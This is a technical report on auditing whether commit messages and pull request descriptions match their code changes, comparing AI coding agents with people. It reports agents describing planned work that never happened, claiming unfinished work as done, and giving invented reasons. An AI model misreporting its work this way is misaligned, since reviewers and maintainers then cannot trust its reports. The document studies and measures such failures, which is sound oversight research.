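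A mismatch between message and diff can be legitimate even when it is meant to conceal something. "Check the length before copying" would match its diff, because it describes the change and leaves out only why it matters. "Tidy up address handling" would be a mismatch if the commit also blocked a kind of request that the program used to accept. The project may still have good reason to prefer that message for a few weeks, provided that the people responsible for the code know what the commit really does. The message then misleads outsiders for a limited time, but the change has not evaded review.

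An auditor cannot tell from the diff whether those people knew. The malicious event-stream commit also had a routine-sounding message, but the maintainers did not know about the backdoor. An auditor has to ask the security team for its list of unreleased fixes or, after the release, look for a public notice about the vulnerability. If the notice doesn't link to the commit, that proves little, since Islam and Zacchiroli found links to a fix in only about 11% of the records in OSV, a large public database of vulnerabilities.

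Counting legitimate mismatches and reporting them separately is better than dropping them. If an auditor excused them in human commits but counted them in an agent's, the agent would look worse than it is.

The table below lists the causes and the kind of evidence for each. "Counted" means researchers have measured how common the cause is, though none of the studies above measured how many mismatches it produces. "Accounts" means the explanation comes from what developers or researchers say about the practice. "Reasoning" means the explanation follows from how people use Git, with no count or account to support it.

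| Cause | Usual mismatch | Does the diff alone reveal the mismatch? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangled commit | Omission | Usually, if the reader can tell the changes apart | Counted |
| Large change described in part | Omission | Usually | Reasoning |
| Lack of time or motivation | Omission, placeholder text | Usually | Accounts |
| Message older than the last edit | Phantom change, omission | Usually | Reasoning |
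| Squashing or rebasing | Phantom change, omission | Usually | Rewriting counted; effect on messages by reasoning |
| Automated or copied message | Omission, wrong file or function | Usually | Counted |
| Template with a fixed list of types | Wrong operation, false purpose | In part | Reasoning |
| Reason kept in a linked issue | None, or an omission if the message is only a link | No, the linked page is needed | Links counted |
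| Deliberate vagueness about a security fix | Omission, false purpose | In part; it cannot show whether the vagueness was authorized | Accounts |

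## Selecting agent commits and a fair human comparison

To compare an agent's mismatch rate with the human baseline, an auditor needs one set of commits written by the agent and one written by people. Git has no field that records whether a person or an agent wrote a commit, so the auditor has to infer this from the traces agents leave, which are incomplete.

### Finding an agent's commits

Some agents commit from their own accounts. GitHub's Copilot agent, for example, appears as the author `Copilot`. Others commit under the developer's name and add a trailer, a line in a fixed format at the end of the message. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, adds `Co-Authored-By: Claude`. Pull requests give further clues, such as a branch name beginning with `copilot/` or a `codex` label for OpenAI's agent. A configuration file such as `CLAUDE.md` shows that someone has set up an agent for the project,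 but not which commits it wrote.

Searching for any one kind of trace finds only part of the activity. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched a collection of more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to late 2025. Searching only for the agent's own address as author would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Almost all the others had a trailer or a similar notice in the commit message.

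Whether to search pull requests or commits also depends on the agent. AIDev lists 814,522 pull requests from Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits with its signature. For Claude Code, the counts are 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. Khosravani and Mockus attribute Codex's low commit count to squash merges, which drop the agent's name from the final commit.

A search for every known trace will still miss some agent commits, because signatures are optional. Anthropic's documentation lists the Claude trailer as a default that users can switch off. *Agentic Much?* reports that some developers had told Claude Code in writing not to sign its commits (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026). The study also examined 500 projects where the share of agent-signed commits had fallen to zero. Half of them had since added or edited a configuration or instruction file for an agent,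 so they were probably still using one. Counts based on signatures are therefore a lower bound on agent activity.

An individual label can still be wrong. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, for a time credited Copilot as co-author of commits even when the developer had not used it, according to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*. Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand and found that the label was right for every commit from a known agent account, and for 75% of commits with a message signature in their 2025 sample and 90.5% in their 2026 sample. Checking about 50 labels before the audit starts should expose a bad search pattern.

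Agent commits without a signature end up in the human group. Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, found explicit signs of AI use in 334 of AIDev's 6,618 "human" pull requests, or 5.0%. The true share is probably higher, since that count covers only people who left the signs in. A commit can also combine human code with a machine-written message. GitHub (2025) announced that Copilot can suggest the message when somebody edits a file on GitHub's website, and the resulting commit may look entirely human.

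Agent commits mislabeled as human make the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose people's true mismatch rate is 5% and the agent's is 8%. If 5% of the "human" commits are really the agent's, the measured human rate will be 5.15%, a negligible difference. If 30% are, it will be 5.9%, and the gap between the groups will shrink from 3 points to 2.1.

A small extra sample of human commits from before mid-2021 is a useful check, because AI coding assistants were not yet in general use. People's own habits have changed since then, so this sample shouldn't replace the main one.

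### Recognizing unsigned commits from their content

A detector that recognized unsigned agent commits would solve much of this problem. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such detectors on 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 active public repositories. They used signatures to label commits by Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules, and left out Codex because their rules could not identify its commits. They then removed the signatures, tool links and templates, trained detectors on some repositories and tested them on others.

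Their main measure, ROC AUC, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The best detector on the full test set reached 0.859 by weighting the words in a commit by how distinctive they are.

Agents wrote only 5.9% of the commits in the test. At the threshold the researchers had chosen in advance, the detector found about half of the agent commits, with a precision of 0.332. Out of 1,000 commits, agents would have written 59, and the detector would flag about 29 of those along with about 59 human commits.

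Some of those 59 may be unsigned agent commits, in which case the true precision is higher. Ghaleb's results make this plausible. He trained a classifier on pull requests with the AI markers removed, then looked at which pull requests labeled human it scored as likely to be an agent's. Explicit markers appeared in 39.1% of those scoring above 0.9, compared with 5.0% overall. Horikawa and colleagues do not know which way mislabeled commits bias their results.

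A more serious problem for an audit is that much of the detectors' signal is message length. The message alone gave an AUC of 0.859, as high as the message and diff together, while the diff alone gave 0.716. The best detector's AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.600 when Claude Code's commits were compared only with human commits of similar size from the same repository and month. An auditor who used such a detector to pick agent commits would pick mostly those with long messages. Long messages have more room for mistakes, so the selection itself would raise the agent's mismatch rate.

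Detectors also fail on agents missing from their training data. One trained without any Claude Code commits found 0.5% of them at its chosen threshold. On Copilot commits, the AUC of a detector trained on June 2025 data fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, then recovered to 0.78, apparently because Copilot's message templates became less common for a while. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a general language model given 16 labeled examples, did no better, scoring 0.802 on a smaller sample.

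An auditor can still use a high score to choose which "human" commits to ask about, but only recorded attribution is a sound basis for deciding who wrote what. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that projects require disclosure, for example with a trailer that automated checks look for. A company that requires disclosure before its audit will have a much cleaner sample than one that tries to reconstruct authorship afterwards.

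### How agent and human commits differ

The same data show how unlike the two groups are. These are medians over all the commits in each group.

| Author | Commits | Words in message | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2020–21 | 2,504,139 | 7 | 16 |
| People, 2023–24 | 2,509,950 | 8 | 16 |
| People, 2025–26 | 2,654,096 | 9 | 21 |
| Claude Code | 141,034 | 65 | 60 |
| Copilot | 27,179 | 14 | 26 |
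| Cursor | 1,160 | 36 | 41 |
| Google Jules | 313 | 56 | 36 |
| Devin | 75 | 60 | 47 |

Pooling messages lets the busiest repositories dominate, so Horikawa and colleagues also took the median word count within each repository and then the median of those medians. By this measure, a typical Claude Code message has 73 words, compared with 10 for a typical human message from the same repositories and period.

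The difference in message length persists within repositories much more than the difference in code. In a typical repository, a random Claude Code commit has a longer message than a random human commit about 85% of the time, counting ties as half, but it adds more lines of code only about 61% of the time. Part of the gap in the last column of the table probably arises because agents make more commits in some projects than in others. Robbes and colleagues also found that agent commits were larger, with a median of 31 added lines against 11 for human commits.

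Agent and human commits also differ in the type of work they contain. Robbes and colleagues sorted 790 Claude Code commits by type and found that 35.7% added features and 7.1% were chores such as updating dependencies. An earlier study of human commits had found 17% features and 31% chores. But the mix also depends on whether the sample is drawn from pull requests or direct commits. Khosravani and Mockus classified both for Devin using the same rules, and features made up 45% of its pull requests but 21% of its direct commits.

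These differences affect how well people and agents describe their changes. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that agents tend to write better messages for documentation and tests than for features and bug fixes. The human comparison should therefore come from the same repositories and months, with a similar mix of tasks and diff sizes. Horikawa and colleagues' size ranges (1–10, 11–100, 101–1,000 and over 1,000 changed lines) are coarse enough to be practical.

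The audit should also report each agent's results separately, because agents have distinct habits. In Ghaleb's earlier *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), a classifier told five agents apart with an F1 score of 97.2% (F1 combines precision and recall). A single rate for all agents would mostly describe whichever agent had the most commits in the sample.

### Counting claims instead of messages

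Message length is the only difference between agent and human commits that an auditor shouldn't match on. Writing 73-word messages is part of how Claude Code works, so comparing only its short messages with human ones would leave out most of its work. The auditor can account for length directly by counting the claims in each message.

Every extra claim is another chance to be wrong. If each claim has a probability *q* of being false, independently of the others, a message with *k* claims has at least one false claim with probability

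1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a message contains at least one wrong claim is 2.0% with two claims and 9.6% with ten. Someone who writes ten-claim messages would therefore have nearly five times the mismatch rate of an equally careful person who writes two-claim messages.

Two and ten claims per message are realistic. The message in the reminder program contains eight claims in 43 words. At that density, a 10-word message would contain about two claims and a 73-word message about 14, although agents may well use more words per claim.

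Here is an invented audit in which the two ways of counting disagree.

| | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 450 | 450 |
| Claims the diff can settle | 900 | 3,600 |
| False claims | 18 | 54 |
| False claims per 100 claims | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Messages with a false claim | 17 (3.8%) | 45 (10.0%) |

The agent's messages are more than twice as likely as people's to contain a false claim, but its individual claims are slightly more accurate. The rate per claim is the fairer way to compare an agent's accuracy with people's. The rate per message is still worth reporting because it shows how often someone who reads a whole message will encounter a false claim.

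Claims in the same commit message are not independent, since a single misunderstanding can make several of them wrong. Treating 3,600 claims as 3,600 separate observations would therefore make the confidence interval too narrow. One remedy is to resample whole commits at random, with replacement, many times and measure how much the rate varies. The labelers also need a rule for splitting sentences into claims, and practice in applying it to both groups.

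The kinds of claim in a message also matter. "Adds a test" is easier to get right than "behaviour is unchanged", and a longer message may contain more claims of the harder kind. With enough data, an auditor can separate claims about files from claims about behaviour and compare agents with humans within each group.

Omissions need to be counted separately from false claims, because an omitted change leaves no claim to check. The natural rate is omissions per significant change in the diff. Agents may do relatively well on this measure, since a long message has room to mention more changes. A single rate combining omissions and false claims would hide that.

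### Do agents write more accurate messages?

Pham and Ghaleb (2026) compared agents and people directly in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, using samples from 647 agent and 571 human pull requests in AIDev. They concluded that agents describe individual commits better, but people are better at summarizing whole pull requests.

| Median score | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
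| Similarity of commit message to patch | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Commit message quality, rated by GPT-4o | 4/10 | 2/10 |
| Similarity of pull request description to commit messages | 0.86 | 0.88 |

All three differences are statistically significant, but the third is very small. None of the scores directly measures whether a message is true.

The first comes closest but doesn't compare the message with the patch. Pham and Ghaleb used CodeT5, an older language model, to generate a message from each patch. A second model converted the generated message and the original into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and the score measures how similar the two lists are. An agent's message could score higher simply because machine-written texts resemble each other. Like Zhang and colleagues' screening of human messages, this method also gives people lower scores for mentioning anything outside the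 patch, and gives accurate messages lower scores when the model misinterprets the patch.

This kind of score is also poor at catching false details. "Add retry() to the mailer" and "Remove retry() from the mailer" have the same subject and nearly the same words, so they are likely to score as similar even though one must be false.

GPT-4o's ratings have a similar weakness. Pham and Ghaleb warn that language models may prefer text like their own. GPT-4o also applied general criteria for a good commit message, so part of the agents' advantage may come from giving a reason, whether or not it was true. Both groups did badly, which is perhaps more striking than the agents' advantage.

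The third score compares a pull request's description with its commit messages and doesn't involve the code. A phantom change that appears in both would therefore raise the score, while a description that adds useful background would lower it. The gap of 0.02 is weak evidence that agents struggle to summarize.

A researcher could test for the suspected bias with fairly little effort by having a language model rewrite the human messages in its own style, checking that the facts are unchanged, and scoring them again. If the scores rose by 0.04 or more, style alone could explain the agents' lead on the first measure. Until somebody does this, the results are compatible with agents being somewhat more accurate than people, about equal, or somewhat less accurate.

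### Causes peculiar to agents

An agent can write a paragraph in seconds, so lack of time does not explain why some of its commit messages don't match their diffs. Three other explanations are plausible, though some have better evidence than others.

An agent's commit message may describe its plan instead of the result. Copilot often opens a pull request with a commit called "Initial plan", which Ghaleb found distinctive enough to help identify Copilot's work. In February 2026, 26.3% of the Copilot messages in Horikawa and colleagues' data had such a line. If the work goes differently and nobody updates the text, the planned steps that weren't carried out become phantom changes.

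Gong and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation. Among 432 pull request descriptions that partly or wholly failed to match the code, phantom changes made up 45.4% of cases overall and 74.0% of Copilot's. Placeholder text made up another 18.8% overall. The researchers advise reviewers to first check that the diff isn't empty. But they did not examine when the agent wrote each description, so the link to planning is an inference. Many of the 432 were also selected by an automatic score that penalizes descriptions for mentioning tests or documentation the diff doesn't touch, which probably raised the share of phantom changes.

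An agent may also report unfinished work as done. The evidence for this is more direct, but the false claims that *AgentSWE* documented were in final reports to the user. The same agent could easily repeat them in a commit message, though how often this happens is unknown.

The third possibility is that the agent invents a reason for the change. Agents often give reasons. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) rated 70.4% of 2,823 commit messages as high quality, meaning broadly that they had both a description and a rationale. Codex was the exception, at 31.3%. The rating does not measure whether the rationale was true. Of the three explanations, this one has the weakest evidence for present-day agents, because the invented reasons researchers have documented came from an early ChatGPT model.

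Agents and people share other causes of mismatches. Omissions were the largest category for Cursor (52.8% of its mismatches) and Devin (41.0%), and a large commit with several changes is as hard for an agent to summarize as for a person. Templates also affect both groups. Of the 790 Claude Code commits that Robbes and colleagues examined, 65% used the Conventional Commits format, and Horikawa and colleagues found that agents use it about as often as people in the same repositories.

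Finally, some mismatches are partly the developer's responsibility. A developer may edit the code after the agent has written the message, or ask for further changes and keep the original message. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests had needed further changes. The auditor should record these mismatches separately if the history shows who made the last edit.

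### Commit, squashed commit or pull request

The right unit depends on what the auditor wants to know. Original commits are best for checking whether an agent describes its own work accurately, because the same agent usually wrote both the diff and the message. However, original commits may be gone after a squash merge, and some contain only an opening plan.

An auditor who wants to learn whether a project's history is reliable should examine the commits on the main branch, since later readers will use those. Squashed commits belong in a separate group. Robbes and colleagues had to label a squashed commit as AI-assisted even if an agent had made only part of it, and an auditor who does the same will attribute some human errors to the agent.

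Pull requests are a better unit than commits for checking what reviewers were told. The audit then compares each pull request's description with its combined diff. Pull requests are also the only practical choice for Codex, because Khosravani and Mockus could detect Codex from commits in only 37 of the 84,704 repositories that AIDev lists as having Codex pull requests.

The auditor must use the same unit for people and agents, but the two groups divide their work differently. Pham and Ghaleb found that agents and people changed almost the same number of lines per pull request (medians of 90 and 88), but the median agent pull request had one commit and the median human one had two. An agent often puts a whole task in one commit, while a person may split it across two.

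Comparing only single-commit pull requests avoids most of these difficulties. The commit and the pull request then have the same diff, and there are no earlier messages to combine. At least half of agents' pull requests qualify. Fewer human ones do, and those that qualify probably involve smaller tasks, so the auditor still has to match on diff size. The comparison also provides little evidence about long, multi-commit changes, which need a separate sample.

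## Checking with rules and similarity scores

People who compare messages with diffs by hand give the most trustworthy verdicts, but they can cover only a few hundred commits. A program can check thousands in minutes. The programs that need the least computation work without analyzing what the code does. Some apply fixed rules to the list of changed files, and others calculate how closely the wording of a message resembles the diff.

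### Comparing the message with the list of files

A file-list rule checks the claims that are easiest to settle, such as whether a commit touched any tests. dos-kernel, a free tool by Anthony Chaudhary for checking agents' reports against what they actually did, includes a rule of this kind called `commit-audit`. It uses only the subject, which is the first line of the message, and works roughly like this:

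1. Look in the subject for a concrete claim, such as fixing something or adding tests. If there is none, give no verdict.
2. List the files the commit changed and note which are tests and which are documentation.
3. Flag the commit if the files don't support that kind of claim, for example if the subject announces a fix and no file changed.

The reminder commit would pass. Its subject is "Fix crash on missing email address", and the diff changes a code file, `notify.py`. The false claim about a new test is in the body of the message, which the rule ignores. If the developer had put "Add a test for the new case" in the subject, the rule would have flagged it.

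The project published its first results in June in *The drift-rate scoreboard* (2026), which covered 12 public repositories, each with at least 500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and at least 20 commits signed by agents. It took up to 300 of the newest agent commits from each repository, 3,000 in all. Of these, 1,715 made a claim the rule could check. The rule flagged 21 of those (1.2%), and the project then reviewed the flags by hand.

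| What the flagged commit did | Flags |
|---|---|
| Edited documentation, under a subject worded like a change to the program | 9 |
| Removed more test lines than it added, under a subject about tests | 5 |
| Used "test" in another sense, or changed a test file the rule didn't recognize | 4 |
| Claimed a fix and changed nothing | 3 |

Only the last three are plainly false, which gives the rule a precision of 14% (95% interval 5% to 35%). The five commits that removed tests are less clear, since removing tests may have been the assigned task. If all five were mismatches, precision would rise to 38%.

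Even the three false claims may have an innocent explanation. When the project ran the rule on its own history, it also found commits that claimed a fix but changed nothing, and it explained these as a deliberate convention. Other projects may have similar conventions, and commits that follow them belong with the legitimate mismatches that an auditor reports separately.

The 1.2% also depends on when the project stopped adjusting the rule. The first run flagged 5.1% of claims, or about 87 commits if the number of checkable claims was the same. Three corrections to the rule removed about three quarters of those flags. The corrections were probably right, but the project made them after seeing results from the same repositories, so the false-alarm rate may well be higher on new repositories.

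Reviewing only the flagged commits can also lower the measured rate but not raise it, because it can expose false alarms but not missed mismatches. The project does not report checking any of the 1,694 commits that passed, so the rule's detection rate is unknown. Three false claims in 1,715 commits is therefore a minimum. The true number could be much higher, especially since the rule does not check most of the text in a long agent message.

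Some of the rule's verdicts are also debatable in principle. For example, the scoreboard calls it a mismatch when a commit's subject says "tests pass" but the commit touches no test file. A diff can't show whether tests pass, so the right verdict is "cannot tell".

The same tool's `verify` command, which reports whether a planned piece of work has been delivered, can require very little evidence. In the introductory example, the user commits an empty `login()` function with the message "AUTH1: ship the login endpoint", and `verify` reports the work as shipped because it finds the label "AUTH1" in the subject. The only evidence is text that the commit's author wrote. The project acknowledges part of this limit, stating that the tool establishes whether work landed, not whether the code is any good.

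A later page, dos-kernel's *How AI built the software you already use*, lists 19 repositories by name. Eighteen score 100%, and the project's own scores 98%. The project names other people's repositories only when their results are clean, so these scores can't be used to estimate how often agents' messages are false.

### A weighted score for pull requests

Gong and colleagues used a broader check on a much larger sample. They took agent pull requests from AIDev's more popular repositories and kept those that were closed, had a permissive license and belonged to one of the six most common task types. This left 23,247. They then scored each description on three signals:

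- **Scope:** whether the description is long enough for the amount of code changed.
- **File type:** whether the diff changes the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation.
- **Task type:** whether the wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix" or "feature".

The total is a weighted sum:

*s* = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type.

File type has the largest weight because it provides the most concrete evidence. A description with a total below 0.61 counts as a mismatch.

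To choose that threshold and test the score, two of the researchers labeled 600 pull requests as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.892. Measured against the clearly misaligned cases, the score had a precision of 74.2% and a detection rate of 54.8%. The published percentages are possible only if 42 of the 600 were misaligned and the score flagged 23 of them, missed 19, and flagged 8 others. The researchers chose the threshold to do well on these same labels, though it barely changed when they repeated the choice on different subsets.

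The score flagged 406 of the 23,247 pull requests, or 1.7%. That figure includes false alarms and leaves out mismatches the score missed, although Gong and colleagues call it the prevalence of serious mismatches.

The validation sample can be used to roughly correct the published detection rate. The researchers drew the sample to cover the whole range of scores, so flagged pull requests made up about 5% of it, three times their share of the full data. Of the 569 sampled pull requests that passed, 19 (3.3%) were misaligned. If the same share of the 22,841 that passed in the full data were misaligned, the score would have missed about 760 mismatches. About 300 of the 406 flags would be real mismatches. The true misalignment rate would then be about 4.6%, and the detection rate would be 28%, roughly half the published figure.

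This estimate depends heavily on 19 pull requests. It may also be too high, because a sample that covers all scores evenly would include too many descriptions that barely passed, and those are probably worse than the rest. Still, the true rate is probably well above 1.7%.

The share of pull requests flagged ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot. Copilot wrote 12% of the pull requests and received 58% of the flags. Codex wrote 72% of the pull requests, so the overall rate mostly reflects Codex. Claude Code's 0.9% comes from two flags in 220 pull requests, too few to distinguish its rate from most of the other agents' rates.

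Flag rates varied less by task type. The score flagged 4.0% of chores and 3.5% of refactorings, but only 1.0% of documentation and test changes. But it flagged 13.7% of Copilot's test pull requests. The score should catch cases where an agent says it added tests but didn't, because those will fail the file-type signal.

### Why omissions tend to pass

The weights make the score better at finding some kinds of mismatch than others. How much better depends on the range of each signal, which Gong and colleagues don't give. They do state that the total runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1, so each signal probably runs from 0 to 1 too.

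| Signals that fail completely | Total | Result at 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Pass |
| Scope | 0.7 | Pass |
| Task type | 0.7 | Pass |
| File type | 0.6 | Flag |
| Scope and task type | 0.4 | Flag |

A description can be flagged solely for mentioning tests the diff doesn't contain, but one that is far too short for its diff still passes if the other two signals are perfect. The check is therefore more likely to miss omissions than phantom changes that involve tests or documentation.

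On the same assumption, a complete failure on file type puts the score only 0.01 below the threshold. If the threshold were 0.60, that failure alone would no longer be enough for a flag. Gong and colleagues report that the relative order of the rates stayed consistent for thresholds from 0.55 to 0.65, but the number of flags may still have changed. An auditor who adopts the score should plot how many pull requests fall just above and just below the threshold.

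The scope signal is also a crude test for omissions because it measures only length. The reminder message has 43 words for a diff of seven changed lines, so it should do well on scope even though it leaves out the shorter mail timeout. The score might still flag the commit because the message claims a test that doesn't exist. Without that false claim, the message would probably pass despite the omission. A malicious change of one or two lines under a long, routine description would be hard to catch with this signal.

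The researchers acknowledge that the same signal can penalize accurate messages. For example, the short message "Rename `user` to `account` throughout" may completely describe a 2,000-line diff. An agent that habitually writes long descriptions will also seldom fail on scope, whatever it leaves out.

These weaknesses affect the published breakdown of mismatch types. Phantom changes outnumber omissions there, 45.4% to 22.0%, but the researchers had used the score to select 374 of the 974 pull requests they searched for mismatches. A random sample would probably contain a larger share of omissions. Even in this sample, omissions were the largest group among refactorings, at 40.5%, and among Codex's pull requests, at 41.9%.

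### Measuring similarity

A similarity measure needs no rules about files or tasks. The usual method is to use an embedding model to turn the message and the diff into lists of numbers, then compare the lists. A low similarity is supposed to indicate a mismatch.

Gong and colleagues tried this with a small embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, on the same pull requests, and it flagged 60.0% of them. On the 600 labeled pull requests, it detected 78.6% of the mismatches, but its precision was only 8.3%. Flagging pull requests at random would have had a precision of about 7.0%, the share of the sample that was misaligned. The model's false-alarm rate was about 65%, compared with 1.4% for the weighted score.

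Requiring both methods to agree didn't help much. It removed two of the weighted score's eight false alarms but also lost four of its 23 correct flags.

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, also used similarity measures on AIDev and reached a much more favorable conclusion. They compared descriptions with diffs for 24,014 merged agent pull requests and 5,081 merged human ones. They measured similarity with TF-IDF, which counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones, and with CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which are embedding models trained on code.

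| Median similarity of description to diff | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| CodeBERT | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The researchers conclude that agents' and people's descriptions both fit the code well, and that agents' descriptions fit at least as well as people's. But the same descriptions score 0.09 or 0.94 depending on the measure, so a high score alone is not evidence of a good match. Even the lowest CodeBERT score for a human pull request was 0.63, and descriptions and diffs may score high simply because both are about software.

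Scoring each description against a different pull request's diff would test the similarity measure. If those scores were nearly as high as the scores against the descriptions' own diffs, the measure would be almost useless for finding mismatches. Ogenrwot and Businge report no such comparison and no hand-labeled examples, so we can't tell from their results how many descriptions are false. They also left out pull requests that were never merged, which may have excluded many mismatches, because the cases Gong and colleagues flagged were much less likely to be merged.

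Liu and colleagues compared automatic measures with human verdicts. They had each of three small language models write messages for 268 diffs and found errors in 14.2% to 21.6% of the messages, depending on the model. Most of the errors contradicted the diff. They then tested 26 measures, including similarity to the code, overlap with the original human message and the models' confidence in each word.

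The best single measure the researchers highlight had a ROC AUC of 0.62, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give. A combination of measures reached 0.75, but they appear to have fitted and tested it on the same messages, which would make it look better than it is. The combination's accuracy was at most 78.9%, and calling every message correct would have done just as well, since about 79% of the messages had no error.

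Similarity between the message and the code had an AUC of 0.62, and the published figures imply that messages more similar to the code were more often wrong. Overlap with the human message, reported on the same scale, had an AUC of 0.35, meaning that errors were more common where overlap was low, as one would expect. If this reading is right, flagging the messages least similar to the code would be worse than choosing at random.

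A plausible explanation is that specific messages borrow more words from the code and also make more claims that can be wrong. "Update code" resembles hardly any diff but is almost never false. One faulty message in the study described a fix to Nomad, a program that schedules work across servers, as one for "protocol version 3", but the code was for versions below 3. That was the message's only error, and similarity scores tend to miss such details.

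Similarity also seems to depend partly on length. Of the features Pham and Ghaleb tested, commit message length best predicted whether an agent's pull request description closely resembled its commit messages. High similarity scores were more common when the messages had at least 13 words. Pham and Ghaleb suggest that maintainers use length to find descriptions that need extra review. This may find placeholder text, but it won't find a long description of work the agent never did.

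### One set of pull requests, several rates

The choice of checker affects both the overall rate and which agents look worst. Gong and colleagues applied the two methods below to the same pull requests.

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged by weighted score | Flagged by embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 83.5% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 76.8% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 74.5% |
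| Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 52.7% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 75.5% |
| All | 23,247 | 1.7% | 60.0% |

Devin has the lowest rate by the weighted score but the third highest by the embedding model. Task types also rank differently. The embedding model marks features as suspect most often, at 69.7%, but the weighted score puts them below average. The weighted score is more trustworthy because it matched the human labels far better. Even so, a ranking of agents from any one checker may partly reflect how well each agent's writing style suits that checker.

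For the same reason, the scoreboard's 1.2% and Gong and colleagues' 1.7% measure different things. The first figure is for subject lines with a checkable claim, and the second is for whole pull request descriptions. The scoreboard is about a year newer, but its lower figure is not evidence that agents improved in that year.

AIDev's agent pull requests run from December 2024 to July 2025, and no newer study appears to have repeated Gong and colleagues' measurement. Agents and their templates have changed a lot since then. Copilot's 8.7% in particular is best treated as historical until someone computes the same score on recent pull requests, which would take little effort.

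Neither the scoreboard nor the study by Gong and colleagues included checks of human work, so they don't show whether agents are worse than people. An auditor can run the same rule on both groups with almost no extra work, but the rule may make different errors on each. For example, a scope signal would penalize people for writing short messages, and a subject-line rule would skip any human-written subject line too vague to contain a claim. The auditor therefore needs to measure precision and detection rate separately for people and agents.

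Measuring a rule's detection rate requires a reviewer to manually check some of the commits that the rule passed. Suppose a rule flags 40 of 2,000 agent commits, and a reviewer confirms 30 of the flags. The reviewer then checks a random sample of 200 of the 1,960 passed commits and finds six mismatches. At that 3% rate, the rule would have missed about 59 mismatches. Adding the 30 confirmed flags gives an estimated true rate of 89 in 2,000, or 4.4%, more than twice the share that the rule flagged. Because the sample contained only six mismatches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9% to 7.8%.

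An auditor should finalize the rules on a separate set of commits before applying them to the commits being audited. If a rule still needs correcting after that, the auditor should report the rates from before and after the correction, as on the scoreboard.

Simple rules are most useful for mismatches that can be detected without understanding the code. A short script can find empty diffs, placeholder text such as "[WIP]" and claims about tests where no test file changed. It should search the whole message, because agents put most of their claims below the subject line. Detecting wrong details and omitted changes to behaviour requires a checker that can analyse what the code does.

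## Checking with a language model, and the review load it creates

A language model can read a message and a diff together, so it can detect mismatches that rules and similarity scores miss, such as a diff that shortens a timeout when the message says behaviour is unchanged. Most such checkers need no training. A script sends the model a prompt containing the message, the diff and a question about whether they agree, then records the answer.

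### What the model sees and returns

Zhang and colleagues used a typical prompt in their benchmark, CodeFuse-CommitEval. It tells the model to act as an expert code reviewer and asks whether the message describes the actual changes, whether the diff touches the files and functions the message names, and whether the message gets the scope right, leaves out anything important, or contains anything false. The model returns a verdict of consistent or inconsistent, an explanation, and a list of specific problems.

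The list of problems is nearly as useful as the verdict, because a reviewer can go straight to the disputed claim. But the prompt has no "cannot tell" option, so for the reminder commit, the model would have to count "All tests pass" as a fault or not, with no instruction on which to choose. An auditor writing a prompt should add that option and ask for one verdict per claim.

How specific the message is also matters. In *Feature suggestion*, a post on the forum of the software company Sourcegraph, a developer describes showing a model a faulty change that they had already caught by hand. The model missed the error at first and found it only after the developer reworded the message and defined a term in it. This is one anecdote, but a vague message does give a model little to check the diff against.

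### A benchmark of altered messages

Large collections of real, hand-labeled mismatches don't seem to exist, so Zhang and colleagues created their own. They started with 50,000 human commits and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the messages to make them false, using the first seven kinds of mismatch listed earlier. For each message, the model picked the kind it had used least among those that suited the message. This produced 49,949 altered messages.

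Claude's screening, described earlier, left 32,160 human messages. An altered message stayed only if the message Claude wrote from the diff agreed with the original and disagreed with the altered version. That left 19,967 altered messages, 40% of those generated. The finished benchmark has 52,127 pairs, 38% of them mismatches.

Zhang and colleagues tested six open-weight models. Each model judged every pair five times, and the majority verdict counted. The plain prompt showed only the changed lines. Three variants added 20 lines of surrounding code, two worked examples, or instructions to reason step by step.

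### Correcting the headline result

According to the paper's abstract, the models on average caught 85.95% of mismatches and correctly passed 63.8% of matching commits, but its detailed results show the reverse.

Those results include the share of each kind of mismatch that each model caught. The average of a model's shares, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind, must equal its overall detection rate. This is the calculation for gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, with the plain prompt.

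| Kind of mismatch | Pairs | Share caught | Number caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong operation | 6,856 | 75.38% | 5,168 |
| Wrong component | 5,242 | 88.42% | 4,635 |
| Phantom change | 4,140 | 95.80% | 3,966 |
| False purpose | 2,983 | 52.23% | 1,558 |
| Wrong function | 381 | 83.20% | 317 |
| Wrong file | 189 | 90.48% | 171 |
| Omission | 176 | 81.25% | 143 |
| Total | 19,967 | 79.92% | 15,958 |

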